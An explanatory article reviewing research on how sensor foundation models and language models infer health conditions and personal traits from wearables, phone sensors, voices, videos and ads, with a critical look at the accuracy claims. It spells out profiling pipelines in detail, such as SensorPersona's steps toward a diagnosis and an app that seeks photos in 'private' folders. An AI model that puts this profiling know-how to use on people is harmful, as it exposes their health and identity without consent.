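The largest wearable model of 2026 is Google's SensorFM. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained it on data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users, then tested it on 35 tasks with almost 14,000 other people. They also tested a model that used only each person's age, sex, BMI and race. Many companies already know these facts about their customers, so the gap between the two models' results is close to the advantage that sensor data gives a company over guessing from those facts alone.

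| Attribute | AUROC from age, sex, BMI and race | AUROC from SensorFM |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 0.637 | 0.912 |
| Smokes | 0.629 | 0.870 |
| Takes medication for depression or anxiety | 0.594 | 0.819 |
| Has a diabetes diagnosis | 0.688 | 0.763 |
| Scores 10 or more on a depression questionnaire | 0.653 | 0.726 |
| Has a high blood pressure diagnosis | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| Has high cholesterol | 0.688 | 0.674 |
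| Has prediabetes | 0.731 | 0.704 |

Sensor data from five million people did not improve predictions of high cholesterol or prediabetes. Basic facts such as age and weight did slightly better on their own. A high AUROC for either condition would therefore mainly reflect the greater risk among older and heavier people. The same goes for estimates of long-term heart risk, which doctors already calculate partly from age and sex.

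SensorFM did best on things people do every day, such as going to work. It was also much better at inferring whether people took psychiatric medication than whether they had depression. This may be because a drug has fairly consistent effects on the body, such as on heart rate, while depression affects different people in different ways. People also either take medication or don't, whereas the cutoff for depression, a questionnaire score of 10, arbitrarily separates people who feel much the same.

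The team also gave SensorFM's predictions to a language model that writes health summaries. Four doctors rated summaries for 31 people without knowing how each was produced. They preferred summaries that used SensorFM's predictions to those based only on basic facts and daily averages, and rated them about the same as summaries based on people's real test results, which covered only metabolic conditions. This is encouraging for a health app, but it also suggests that a summary can read just as well when it relies on guesses instead of test results.

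A model can infer a good deal from step counts alone. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, used minute-by-minute step counts to infer 21 conditions. Their model reached an AUROC of 0.85 for diabetes and 0.83 for heart failure and stroke, but only 0.66 for depression. The average AUROC across all conditions rose from 0.69 with one day of data to 0.73 with a week, because a single day might be atypical, such as a holiday or a sick day.

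Wu and colleagues also tried a simple statistical model with 99 hand-picked features, such as daily totals and the regularity of people's days. It averaged 0.71, slightly below the foundation model. All the methods tended to do well or badly on the same conditions, so the main limit seems to be how much a condition affects walking, and a better model wouldn't help much. They didn't compare these methods with one that used age alone. Older people walk less and have more strokes, so some of the 0.83 may reflect age.

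The paper's own results are good evidence against its claim that step counts are "inherently privacy-preserving". Step counts can reveal heart failure even though they lack the detail about each arm swing that raw motion readings contain.

### The dispute over depression

Depression has attracted perhaps more of this research than any other condition, and the results conflict. The first encouraging results came from two small studies. *StudentLife* (Rui Wang and colleagues, 2014) followed 48 Dartmouth students through a ten-week term and, according to *PULSE* (2026), found that patterns in their phone data correlated with depression, stress and academic performance. A year later, Saeb and colleagues published *Mobile phone sensor correlates of depressive symptom severity in daily-life behavior*, based on two weeks of data from 28 people. People with more severe symptoms moved around less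 and had less regular daily rhythms of movement. The researchers could tell people with symptoms from those without 86.5% of the time using only how evenly they divided their time between places.

Predicting depression from location data worked less well when other researchers tried it on more people. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) got an AUROC of 0.82 with data from 57 students, but only 0.57, slightly better than chance, when they applied the same procedure to 5,262 people across the United States. A 2024 review of studies on undergraduates, *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, gives the 0.82 as its only result for mobility data. Leaving out the 0.57 is understandable in a review about students, and the review rates the quality of the evidence as very low in every study it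 covers.

The GLOBEM project, led from the University of Washington, tested whether models work on datasets they weren't trained on. According to *PULSE*, the researchers tried 18 algorithms on four datasets, and many did little better than chance when trained on some datasets and tested on another. The project has since released data on 497 students from four yearly studies between 2018 and 2021 as a common test for new methods (*GLOBEM Dataset*, 2022).

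There are good reasons to expect such failures. Most students have lectures to go to, so one who stays in their room for three days stands out. In the general population, someone who stays home that long might be a remote worker, a new parent or a pensioner. Normal behaviour also changed in 2020, when staying at home was a public health measure, so patterns learned from students in 2018 might no longer have applied. And with only a few dozen participants, a researcher who tries many features will probably find some that fit by chance.

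A more defensible version of the idea compares people with their own past behaviour. If somebody who usually visits eight places a week now visits two, that is a change for them, even if two is normal for someone else. The evidence for this approach is better, though still patchy. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a review from July 2026, includes a study in which patients' depressive symptoms worsened as they spent more time at home, while manic symptoms were associated with visiting more places. But a 2025 review, *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, found only nine studies that had followed people with diagnosed depression for at least twelve weeks, and only one of these successfully distinguished between worsening, relapse and recovery.

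*Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, a one-year study from August 2026, used a stricter test. The researchers predicted each person's daily symptoms using only earlier data, and checked whether sensor data improved on a simple forecast from that person's own past. It did for some participants but not others, and the useful signals differed from person to person, so nobody knows in advance whether a signal such as phone use will help predict a new user's mood.

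Language models may reduce the need for training data. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had several language-model agents review changes in a person's sleep, activity, movements and phone use, then judge whether symptoms of depression or anxiety had improved, worsened or stayed the same. The agents drew on published research and had no training examples from other participants. They matched or outperformed the best conventional models.

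The result is impressive as engineering, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The agents also received each person's answers to an earlier questionnaire, which are informative even without sensor data. Someone who scored zero can't improve, and someone with an unusually high score will often score lower next time, regardless of what their phone recorded. The conventional models were also weak comparisons, judging by GLOBEM.

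So a model that has only a stranger's sensor data is poor at detecting whether that person is depressed. SensorFM's 0.726 is the best of the large-scale results here, but a model using only age, sex, BMI and race reached 0.653. SensorFM was also tested on people from the same studies as its labelled training data, so its results don't address the objection from Müller and GLOBEM. A system that has followed one person for months, and has a record of how they felt at the start, has a better chance of detecting a change.

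### What a flag means when a condition is rare

Suppose a company runs a health model on 10,000 users, 1% of whom have some condition. The model flags 80% of the users who have the condition (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Both figures would be respectable for this field.

| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
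| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged users, or 7.5%, have the condition. The model wrongly flags one healthy person in ten, and there are 99 healthy people for every ill one, so false flags far outnumber correct ones. If 10% of the users had the condition, 47% of those the model flagged would have it. A test can therefore work well in a clinic, where many patients are ill, but be wrong about most of the people it flags among watch owners in general.

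A flag still raises the chance that a user has the condition from 1% to 7.5%. Doctors often respond to odds like these by ordering a better test. But a model that treats the flag as a finding, and writes "this user probably has the condition" about everyone it flags, will be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

The more conditions a model speculates about, the more healthy people it will wrongly flag. If a model checked every user for 21 conditions, the number Wu and colleagues tested, with 90% specificity for each, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 89% of healthy users for at least one. Real errors overlap, because a person who walks little will look ill in several ways at once. The share would therefore be lower, but the people affected would each get several false diagnoses.

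Further test results can greatly change the estimated probability of illness. In the example, an ill person is eight times as likely as a healthy one to be flagged (80% against 10%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds of illness by eight. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 8 to 99 after one flag (a probability of 7.5%), 64 to 99 after two (39%) and 512 to 99 after three (84%). If the second test doesn't flag the person, the probability falls back to about 1.8%, so a system that keeps the first flag but discards the second result will badly overestimate the risk.

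Running the same model on next week's data is not an independent test, because whatever caused a false alarm this week is probably still there. Suppose half of the 990 false alarms come from something lasting, such as a bad knee. Those 495 people will be flagged again the following week, along with about 26 of the others. Even if 64 of the 80 ill people are also flagged again, a second flag raises the chance of illness only to about 11%, rather than the 39% an independent test would give. More weeks of data from those 495 people would mostly show the same lasting causes again.

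Evidence of a different kind helps more, because it tends to be wrong for different reasons. A blood test result doesn't depend on how somebody walks, and neither does a message to a friend about a tremor or a regular stop at a particular clinic. An assistant with access to a user's messages, location and watch could combine all three, so weak results for any single sensor are not much of a guide to what it could infer.

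## How a language model turns sensor readings into claims about a person

Unlike the health models that researchers fit to labelled data, a general language model can draw conclusions that nobody chose in advance. Given a description of someone's week, it may suggest that they have a new baby, a second job or a bad knee. It also writes the conclusion in an ordinary sentence, so an advertiser or a relative can understand it without knowing statistics.

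*Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from predicting activity labels towards producing narrative accounts of what people are doing. Knowledge from outside the sensor data helps most when different activities produce similar readings. For example, a kitchen motion sensor responds the same way to someone making breakfast and someone looking for aspirin at 3 a.m. *TRACE* (2026), a system for smart homes, distinguishes such cases using what a language model has learned about the usual order of daily activities.

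In an invented example, a phone lies still near a dialysis clinic from seven to eleven every Monday, Wednesday and Friday morning. Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and patients treated in a clinic usually go three times a week for about four hours. Anyone who knows this will suspect that the phone's owner has kidney failure. But no sensor in the phone measures kidney function, so the diagnosis must be added somewhere between the readings and the claim about the owner.

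SensorPersona, a system Yang and colleagues presented in March 2026, is useful to examine because it works in separate steps. An app runs in the background and collects seven kinds of signal: sound, motion, GPS location, network connections, battery level, screen brightness and step count. Language models then use these signals to build a *persona*, a stored set of lasting traits and habits.

### From readings to words

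SensorPersona reads the phone's motion sensors 100 times a second, so a four-hour visit to the clinic produces 1.44 million accelerometer readings. According to *SensorLM* (2025), language models are good at text but perform poorly on long, continuous streams from many sensors at once. Most systems therefore first turn the readings into *sensor cues*, short text descriptions such as "walking" or "near a pharmacy".

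In SensorPersona, a small neural network labels the motion data "still" or "moving". The system turns coordinates into a place name and a list of nearby places, such as a restaurant or an underground station, and keeps the Wi-Fi network's name unchanged. Other software transcribes speech, separates the speakers and labels their emotions. For the phone at the clinic, the cues on a Monday morning might be "still", "near a dialysis clinic" and "battery 81%".

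This step also discards evidence. A phone is labeled "still" whether it is in a patient's coat, a nurse's locker or a waiting driver's car. The raw readings might have shown the car shaking slightly when the driver shifted in the seat, but the language model never receives them. It also can't determine from "near" whether the phone was inside the building.

Some systems preserve more of the uncertainty. *Affective Agent* (2026) describes a wearable system that summarises each five-minute block of data and includes a measure of signal quality, which the language model uses to judge whether a reading is reliable. Separate classifiers estimate stress, mental effort and whether the wearer is too hot or cold. The language model weighs their outputs against the context instead of accepting them as facts.

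Another option is to train a model on sensor data and text together, but few datasets contain both. The SensorLM team used software to write descriptions for 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people. The resulting models can interpret readings more directly, but they lack one advantage of a general language model, which needs no special training on sensor data.

### Merging repeated cues

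If the app described the phone's situation once a minute, a four-hour visit to the clinic would produce 240 almost identical lines. SensorPersona merges such lines because they would cost money to process and could distract the language model from rarer events.

For each moment, the system joins the cues into one piece of text and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares the embedding with the previous one by *cosine similarity*:

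similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

a and b are the two embeddings. The top of the fraction multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means that only their direction affects the score. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5, giving 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which contain hundreds of numbers. The score is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

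SensorPersona merges two moments into one segment if their similarity score is at least 0.3. This threshold is fairly loose, so quite different moments can end up in the same segment. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 cut the text given to the language model by about 26%, with little effect on how many traits the system found. When SensorPersona merges moments, it averages numbers such as battery level, records the share of time each label applied, and keeps all the speech.

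The 240 lines might now be a single one: from 7:04 to 11:06, the phone was still and near a dialysis clinic.

### From a morning to an illness

Next, a language model reads the segments and writes *episodes*, short dated accounts of what the person did. It can check a calendar for weekends and holidays, and search the web to find out what a Wi-Fi name refers to. In the example, it might write that the owner "spent Monday morning at a dialysis clinic". The model has changed "near" to "at", which is a reasonable reading but goes beyond the data.

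The model then reads the episodes from the whole period and looks for traits, such as Yang and colleagues' examples of "frequent cross-border traveler" and "price-sensitive". A physical habit becomes a trait only if it appears consistently across observations, while preferences and facts about someone's identity can become traits more directly. That choice is questionable because a mistake about a person's identity may do more harm than one about when they go jogging.

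| Step | Result in the dialysis example | Knowledge added |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Coordinates and 1.44 million accelerometer readings | None |
| Cues | "Still", "near a dialysis clinic" | What is at those coordinates |
| Merging | One four-hour segment | Which descriptions mean much the same |
| Episode | "Spent Monday morning at a dialysis clinic" | The calendar, and an assumption that the phone was inside |
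| Habit | "Goes to a dialysis clinic three mornings a week" | None beyond counting |
| Medical trait | "Has kidney failure" | How clinics treat kidney failure |

The medical conclusion appears only in the last row, and it depends on the language model's knowledge of dialysis and the assumption that the phone belongs to a patient. The rows above could equally describe a nurse or, except for being inside the building, a driver. A part-time nurse might work the morning session and leave her phone in a locker. A driver might bring a patient from a distant village and wait in the car park with the phone on the dashboard. Their traces match the patient's because all three people follow the patient's treatment schedule.

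The conclusion may still be a good guess, because few people spend four hours beside a dialysis clinic without some connection to it. Suppose 100 phones produce this trace at various clinics, and 80 belong to patients, 12 to staff and 8 to drivers or relatives. A model that concluded "kidney failure" every time would be right 80% of the time, far more often than most guesses about illness from movement or heart rate. But the model would also wrongly attribute a serious illness to 20 people because of their job or someone else's treatment.

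Watching for longer would not help much, because the nurse and the driver will also be back on Wednesday, but a different kind of evidence might. The driver's phone would probably stop at the same second address before and after each visit. A Wi-Fi network with "staff" in its name would suggest the nurse. Two weeks away while the clinic stayed open might mean the nurse was on holiday, although patients can also arrange dialysis elsewhere when they travel.

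### How a trait gains and loses weight

SensorPersona compares each new trait with the ones it has stored. It first finds a group of traits with similar meanings, again using cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.65. A language model then classifies the new trait as agreeing with an existing one, conflicting with it or unrelated to it. If the traits agree, the system combines their evidence, and if they conflict, it keeps both and adjusts their weights.

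The weight of a trait is

w = n · exp(−Δt/γ)

where n is the number of episodes that support the trait, Δt is the number of days since the latest one, and γ is 30 days. Four weeks of visits to the clinic give 12 episodes, so the weight on the day of the last visit is 12. If the visits stop, it falls to about 4.4 after 30 days, 1.6 after 60 and 0.6 after 90. The system eventually deletes traits that get no new support.

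This lets a persona follow changes in someone's life. Eight of the participants in the SensorPersona study went home for a winter break after several weeks of studying or working. In one three-month record, new traits appeared during the break, and an earlier trait quickly regained its weight when the old routine resumed in March.

The formula uses only the latest episode's date, however, and counts earlier episodes in full regardless of their age. A single visit after a gap of 90 days would raise the weight from 0.6 to 13, even if the owner was only there to drop off a friend. The weight of a trait with a long history also takes a long time to fade. A patient who had dialysis for a year would have about 156 episodes. Ninety days after a kidney transplant ended the treatment, the trait would still have a weight of 7.8, higher than that of a new habit with seven episodes up to that day.

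The weight measures how much evidence the system has and how recent it is, not how likely the trait is to be true. Twelve shifts at the clinic give "has kidney failure" the same weight for the nurse as twelve treatments do for the patient. The check for conflicts might not correct the mistake, even if the system later inferred that she was a nurse there, because nurses can have kidney failure too. Each shift could then count as evidence for both traits.

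SensorPersona keeps the dates and descriptions of the episodes behind each trait, so someone who checked the record could see that "has kidney failure" was inferred only from visits to a building.

### What the SensorPersona study measured

Ten men and ten women, aged 18 to 63, used the app on their own phones for up to three months. They included students, professionals and retired people, and their data came from 17 cities on three continents. The recordings totaled 1,580 hours, an average of 79 per person. This is about five waking days, which is not much for identifying lasting traits.

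Afterwards, participants described their own habits and traits, with some examples to guide them. The researchers measured *recall*, the share of these self-described traits that the system found, and *precision*, the share of the system's traits that were accurate. They used a language model to judge both. SensorPersona's recall was up to 31.4% higher than that of the six methods it was compared with, and its precision was up to 32.7% higher. These figures are the largest gaps between SensorPersona and the other methods, so the recall figure doesn't show what share of people's traits the system found.

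Precision is also hard to judge from what people write about themselves. If the system correctly infers that someone is a night owl but they forgot to mention it, the inference may count as an error. Some participants rated their personas highly even when precision was low, and a few said the system had identified plausible traits they hadn't noticed in themselves. The average rating was 4.35 out of 5. Yang and colleagues see these responses as a sign that the precision figures are too low. They may be right, but people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves, so a high rating is weaker evidence than an independent record would be.

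SensorPersona's results are harder to apply to ordinary telemetry because they rely partly on speech. The system uses sound to write its episodes about social life, and its cues include what people said, in which language and with what emotion. The app cut its uploads from 12.5 to 2.4 megabytes an hour by sending sound only when it detected speech, which is the most revealing part of the audio.

It is hard to say precisely how much the results depend on speech, because the researchers tested the system by removing types of trait, not types of signal. A trait such as "price-sensitive" could come from either conversations or visits to discount shops. Still, a large part of the system's success involves psychological and social traits, for which speech is most useful. Removing those traits lowered the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 15.6%, while removing physical traits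 lowered it by 13.7%.

Two of the comparison methods used only speech transcripts and had trouble finding physical routines. Another, AutoLife, used no sound and found mainly routines, along with one-off events that were not stable enough to count as traits. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2024) designed AutoLife to write journals of people's days from phone sensors, without photos or audio, so its inputs are closer than SensorPersona's to telemetry that seems harmless. But they did not design it to find lasting traits, so the missing sound is only one possible reason for its weaker results here.

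A microphone also raises a different kind of privacy problem, because it can record personal facts without the system having to infer them. If the phone's owner tells a friend "I'm on dialysis", the owner has disclosed the fact, though not intentionally to the phone. The recording also includes the friend, a bystander.

Processing a day of data takes about 143,000 tokens (the word fragments into which language models split text) and costs less than a dollar at the prices of GPT-4.1, one of the models in the study. The app used an extra 0.3% of the phone's battery an hour on average, which few people would notice.

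### Sound and motion in Apple's study

Apple researchers tested how much sound and motion each contribute to a simpler inference, what someone is doing. *Using LLMs for Late Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Activity Recognition* (Demirel, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) used 120 clips of 12 activities, such as cooking, reading and playing basketball. Each clip lasted 20 seconds and came from a public collection of recordings made with head-mounted cameras. One program wrote captions for the sounds, another gave the sounds short labels, and a third sorted head movements into six types, such as walking or bending over. The language models then chose among the 12 activities based on these outputs, without seeing the video.

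| Information given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sound captions, sound labels, motion labels and extra context | 68% |
| Sound captions, sound labels and motion labels | 63% |
| Sound captions only | 60% |
| Sound labels only | 41% |
| Motion labels only | 13% |
| Random guessing | 8.3% |

The researchers made up the extra context, such as whether the person was indoors and how fast their heart was beating, so 63% is the better guide to what real sensors would allow. Nearly all of that came from the sound captions. The result for motion alone is so close to guessing that, with 120 clips, the difference could be chance. This doesn't show that motion data is harmless, because six labels summarize it very crudely. Demirel and colleagues expect a more capable motion model to help.

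The mistakes show how a language model can build a convincing story from faulty cues. In one clip, somebody was lifting weights. The sound software labelled the heavy breathing as snorting and detected an animal, and the motion software labelled the movement as bending over. The researchers' instructions to Gemini said that the labels could be wrong, and it rejected a caption about a horse as unlikely indoors. But it still accepted that an animal was present, and concluded that the person was playing with a pet.

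For another clip, the model could answer freely instead of choosing from the list. Given reports of frying, an engine and a sliding door, it concluded that the person was cooking in a food truck. The researchers counted this as mostly correct, since the person was cooking. But the sound identified as an engine could have been an extractor fan. A food truck would explain every cue, including any that were wrong, which makes the answer sound more certain than "cooking" alone.

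The same thing could happen at the dialysis clinic. Kidney failure in the phone's owner would explain the place, the days and the four hours, whereas the explanation that the owner is a driver also requires a second person who is the patient. Adding sound might not settle the matter, because a nurse's phone would pick up a dialysis machine's alarms just as clearly as a patient's phone would.

### Models that write and run code

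Other systems let a language model analyse the readings with code. In *GLOSS* (Choube, Le and colleagues, 2025), several language models share the work of answering a question about someone's phone and watch data. One plans the analysis, another decides what information to request, and a third writes a program that runs on the researchers' own computer. Further models interpret the result and decide whether more data is needed. The cycle can repeat up to five times. The language models receive mostly summary figures, such as totals, rather than large amounts of raw data.

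This makes counting and arithmetic much more reliable. On a sample of about 60 factual questions, GLOSS was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 29.3% for a method that searched the data as text. *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (2024) found a similar gap with daily summaries from wearables. Its system, PHIA, can run code, look at the result and correct its mistakes. It answered 84% of factual questions correctly, while a language model that read the numbers as text answered 22%.

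Without code, a model may also report what it expects instead of what is in the data. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions about up to 500 days of records from each of 200 people, with ten possible answers per question. When asked how strongly two measures were linked, GPT-5.4 was right 63% of the time for pairs with an obvious link, such as steps and calories burned through activity. It was right only 15% of the time for equally strong links that it had to find in the person's data, such as between stress and resting heart rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% and 94% on these questions, so not all language models have this weakness. Across the whole test, letting GPT-5.4 run Python code raised its score from 51% to 71%.

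A language model matching clinic visits to a schedule of dialysis three times a week might overlook a week with only one visit. Code would find that week, and could also check where the phone was before each visit or whether the visits stopped during school holidays. Those checks might well reveal the driver, but the code runs only the checks that the language model requests.

Whether a model's code works also depends on how the data is organised. Wu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *BALMS*, found that PHIA's approach worked well with tidy daily Fitbit summaries, but its programs often failed on raw phone data. Predictions of anxiety from the Fitbit summaries alone were often no worse than those that also used the phone data, and sometimes better. GLOSS, which works on raw readings, avoids some of these difficulties because its developers wrote functions in advance to retrieve each type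 of data.

A system can calculate accurately and still misinterpret the data. Choube and colleagues marked an answer as right if it followed from the reasoning the system had used. This is reasonable for open questions such as whether someone had a busy day, because people define "busy" differently. But a system could define a dialysis patient as anyone who spends four hours at a clinic three times a week, count a nurse's visits correctly, and be marked right for concluding that the nurse is a patient.

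Measuring how often that definition is wrong would require data from people whose health is already known. Narayanswamy and colleagues used such data when they had language models write, test and improve programs that predict health from SensorFM's output. A general language model can call someone a dialysis patient without any labelled examples, but in that case nobody has measured how many of the people it describes that way are actually nurses.

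## How accurate language models are at inferring personal attributes

Researchers test how accurately a language model infers personal attributes by giving it data about people whose age, job or income they already know, then counting its correct answers. The first large test used written posts, and later ones used location traces, smart-home logs, voices, videos and the advertisements people see. Scores range from below 10% to 98%, partly because some kinds of data reveal more than others and partly because some studies chose harder attributes. Many of the studies also lack a fair comparison with guessing.

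### Reddit posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine language models on 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. The task was to infer up to eight attributes of each user: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% with three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

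A single clue can be enough for a model to infer where someone lives. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains about getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this unusual manoeuvre. Even after a commercial tool had deleted the places, dates, organisations and ages it could detect, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

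GPT-4's 85.5% score measures how often it agreed with careful human readers about facts that those readers could find. The researchers created the answer key by reading the same posts as GPT-4, with some help from forum names and web searches, and kept only answers they were at least "quite certain" of. That left 1,066 facts, or about two per user out of a possible eight. The researchers had also picked forums where people were likely to reveal such facts. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 could work out 85.5% of the facts about an ordinary Reddit user.

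Some of the attributes needed hardly any inference. The researchers rated about a quarter of their original labels as the easiest to find, and the anonymising tool reduced GPT-4's accuracy most on these, because people had often stated the attribute directly in such posts. The main results also aren't compared with guessing, which matters most for attributes with few categories. Someone who always guessed the more common sex would be right at least half the time. Location is the most impressive result, because GPT-4 had to name the place without a list of options, and a blind guess would almost never be right.

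### Location traces and smart-home logs

In *HiCoTraj*, Xie, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used data much closer to telemetry. Their software turned each person's movements into a weekly diary that listed the name of each place visited, the time of the visit and the type of activity. A language model extracted facts from the diary, described the person's habits, and then chose a category for their age, income or education. The researchers tested two small open models on the diaries of 6,000 people.

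| Attribute | Categories | Guessing if all categories are equally common | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 25.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Income | 6 | 16.7% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| Education | 5 | 20.0% | 25.4% | 23.8% |

Both models beat this kind of guessing, but some categories were more common than others. Xie and colleagues say that this imbalance was a significant problem for the models, yet they don't report how often always choosing the largest category would be right. If just over a quarter of the people had the same level of education, always guessing that level would be more accurate than either model.

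The people in this test were also simulated. Their data comes from NUMOSIM, a synthetic dataset, although the paper's abstract describes it as real-world. The test therefore shows how well the models recovered the simulated links between income and movement. Real people's movements might reveal more or less about them.

The evidence from homes is older. In *ChatAnalysis* (2024), Jüttner, Fleig and Buchmann gave GPT-4 readings from lamps, doors, thermometers and motion sensors, adapted from a smart-home research dataset. They reported that GPT-4 could infer some daily activities and detect unusual behaviour, but was notably poor at generalising about behaviour over a week. A follow-up, *ChatAnalysis revisited* (2025), also found that language models had trouble with such data, and recommended combining them with specialised software.

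A single kitchen sensor reading may reveal that somebody is cooking, but a job loss is harder to infer because it shows only as a change in routine over days or weeks. GPT-4's difficulty with whole weeks of data would therefore have limited what it could infer about the residents themselves.

### Voices

Phones and smart speakers can record how people sound as well as what they say. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) played 22,064 audio clips to 13 models and told them to ignore the words. Most clips came from public lectures, and the researchers took the speakers' attributes from biographies, public records and existing datasets.

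The models were very good at inferring sex. The nine that the paper lists as open-source averaged 92.9%. But when given clips of coughs, sighs, laughs and similar sounds, no model could tell whether a person was healthy or ill more than half the time, even though those were the only two possible answers.

The results for income are harder to interpret. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right 61% of the time. The paper's examples have three income levels, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. But another model, MERaLION, scored 52%, and HearSay reports that MERaLION gave almost the same mix of answers when it received no sound. If MERaLION was ignoring the voices, 52% is a better estimate of what guessing can achieve on this data, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash's advantage over guessing is about nine percentage points.

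Qwen3-Omni-Flash was right only 8% of the time about social class, which is closely related to income. Random guessing would do much better. The low score suggests that the model and the researchers set the boundaries between classes differently, and it makes the 61% for income less convincing too.

The paper compares random guessing with the best of the 13 models on each attribute. This favours the models, because the best of 13 may have done well partly by luck, and a company profiling strangers would have to choose a model in advance. But the researchers counted refusals as wrong, which works against the models. OpenAI's audio model refused every question about weight, so its score of 0% is no evidence of how well it could infer weight.

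### Everyday video

In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had already posted online, then asked several models and a group of 60 people to infer seven attributes of each video's creator. Both groups could answer "unknown", which the models did often and the people did only for location. The models' accuracy figures exclude their "unknown" answers.

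The table shows the people and two Alibaba models that watched the full videos. The percentage in brackets is the share of questions each model answered.

| Attribute | People | Qwen-VL-Plus | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 67% | 75% (82%) | 88% (43%) |
| Age | 56% | 39% (96%) | 53% (43%) |
| Education | 38% | 41% (95%) | 32% (26%) |
| Marital status | 48% | 33% (1%) | 88% (10%) |
| Income | 23% | 26% (95%) | 16% (14%) |
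| Location | 31% | 16% (95%) | 45% (30%) |
| Occupation | 30% | 35% (92%) | 46% (30%) |

The table doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models' abilities are superhuman. Qwen-VL-Plus answered almost every question except those about marital status and sex, and it was only slightly better than people at inferring occupation and much worse at inferring age. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better on several attributes, but it skipped most of the questions, presumably the hard ones, while the people had to guess even when a video showed nothing useful. A fair test would have compared the model and the people on the same videos.

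The paper's most striking number is unreliable because the text and the results table disagree. According to the text, GPT-4o mini inferred occupation from single frames with 76.9% accuracy but answered only 3.5% of the time. According to the table, its accuracy was 45% and it answered about 15% of the time.

Still, a model that mostly answers "unknown" can threaten privacy if its other answers are usually right. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B performed equally well on a million people's videos, it would state the marital status of about 104,000 of them and be right about 92,000. A company could ignore the people for whom the model answered "unknown". The low answer rate is more reassuring for someone worried about their own video.

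The models' explanations were less dependable than their answers. Zhang and colleagues hid objects in the videos and checked whether the answers changed. Models often cited common objects such as mobile phones as evidence, even though these objects made their answers less accurate. So a plausible explanation isn't good evidence that an inference is sound.

### Advertisements

Facebook chooses advertisements for its users based on what it knows about them, so the advertisements can reveal some of that knowledge to anyone who sees them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) studied 435,314 advertisements shown to 891 Australian volunteers, who installed a browser plugin and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, summarised each browsing session and then inferred six attributes from the summaries.

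The paper compares Gemini with guesses based on national statistics, including always choosing the most common answer in Australia. These guesses fit the volunteers poorly. For party preference, the guess was the conservative Coalition, which only 3% of the volunteers preferred. A more demanding comparison is to always choose the most common answer among the volunteers themselves. The middle column below shows this comparison, calculated from their questionnaires.

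| Attribute | Most common answer among the volunteers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Advantage over guessing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (7 bands) | 21% | 41% | +20 |
| Sex | 64% | 75% | +11 |
| Employment | 57% | 62% | +5 |
| Education | 42% | 45% | +3 |
| Party preference | 37% | 40% | +3 |
| Income (12 bands) | 16% | 9% | −7 |

Advertisements clearly reveal something about age and sex. The gains for education and party preference are so small that chance could explain them. This comparison uses a stricter baseline than a real attacker would have to beat, because an outsider wouldn't know what the volunteers were like, but it comes closer to measuring what the advertisements themselves add.

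Gemini appears to infer income very poorly on this measure, but it was off by an average of 2.7 income bands, compared with 3.1 for a guess based on national statistics. An advertiser who only wants a rough idea of someone's wealth could still find its estimates slightly useful.

Chen and colleagues also asked six people to judge 100 browsing sessions, chosen to match the make-up of the whole group. The best model was right about education 51% of the time and the judges 34%, but always answering "bachelor's degree" would have been right about 42% of the time. For party preference, the best model was right 32% of the time and the judges 25%, and always answering "Labor", Australia's centre-left party, would have beaten both. Matching human judges is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred anything from the data.

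### PRIVA-SEE: inferences from people's own phones

Radway and colleagues tested several kinds of data together on 465 people's own phones, while the other studies tested one kind at a time. Participants in the United States, who each earned $15, installed an app called PRIVA-SEE and gave it access through the usual permission prompts. The app could collect up to 5,000 calendar events and reminders, 5,000 contacts, ten photos and the phone's current but not past locations. It looked for revealing photos, for example by favouring screenshots and folders with names such as "private" or "secret".

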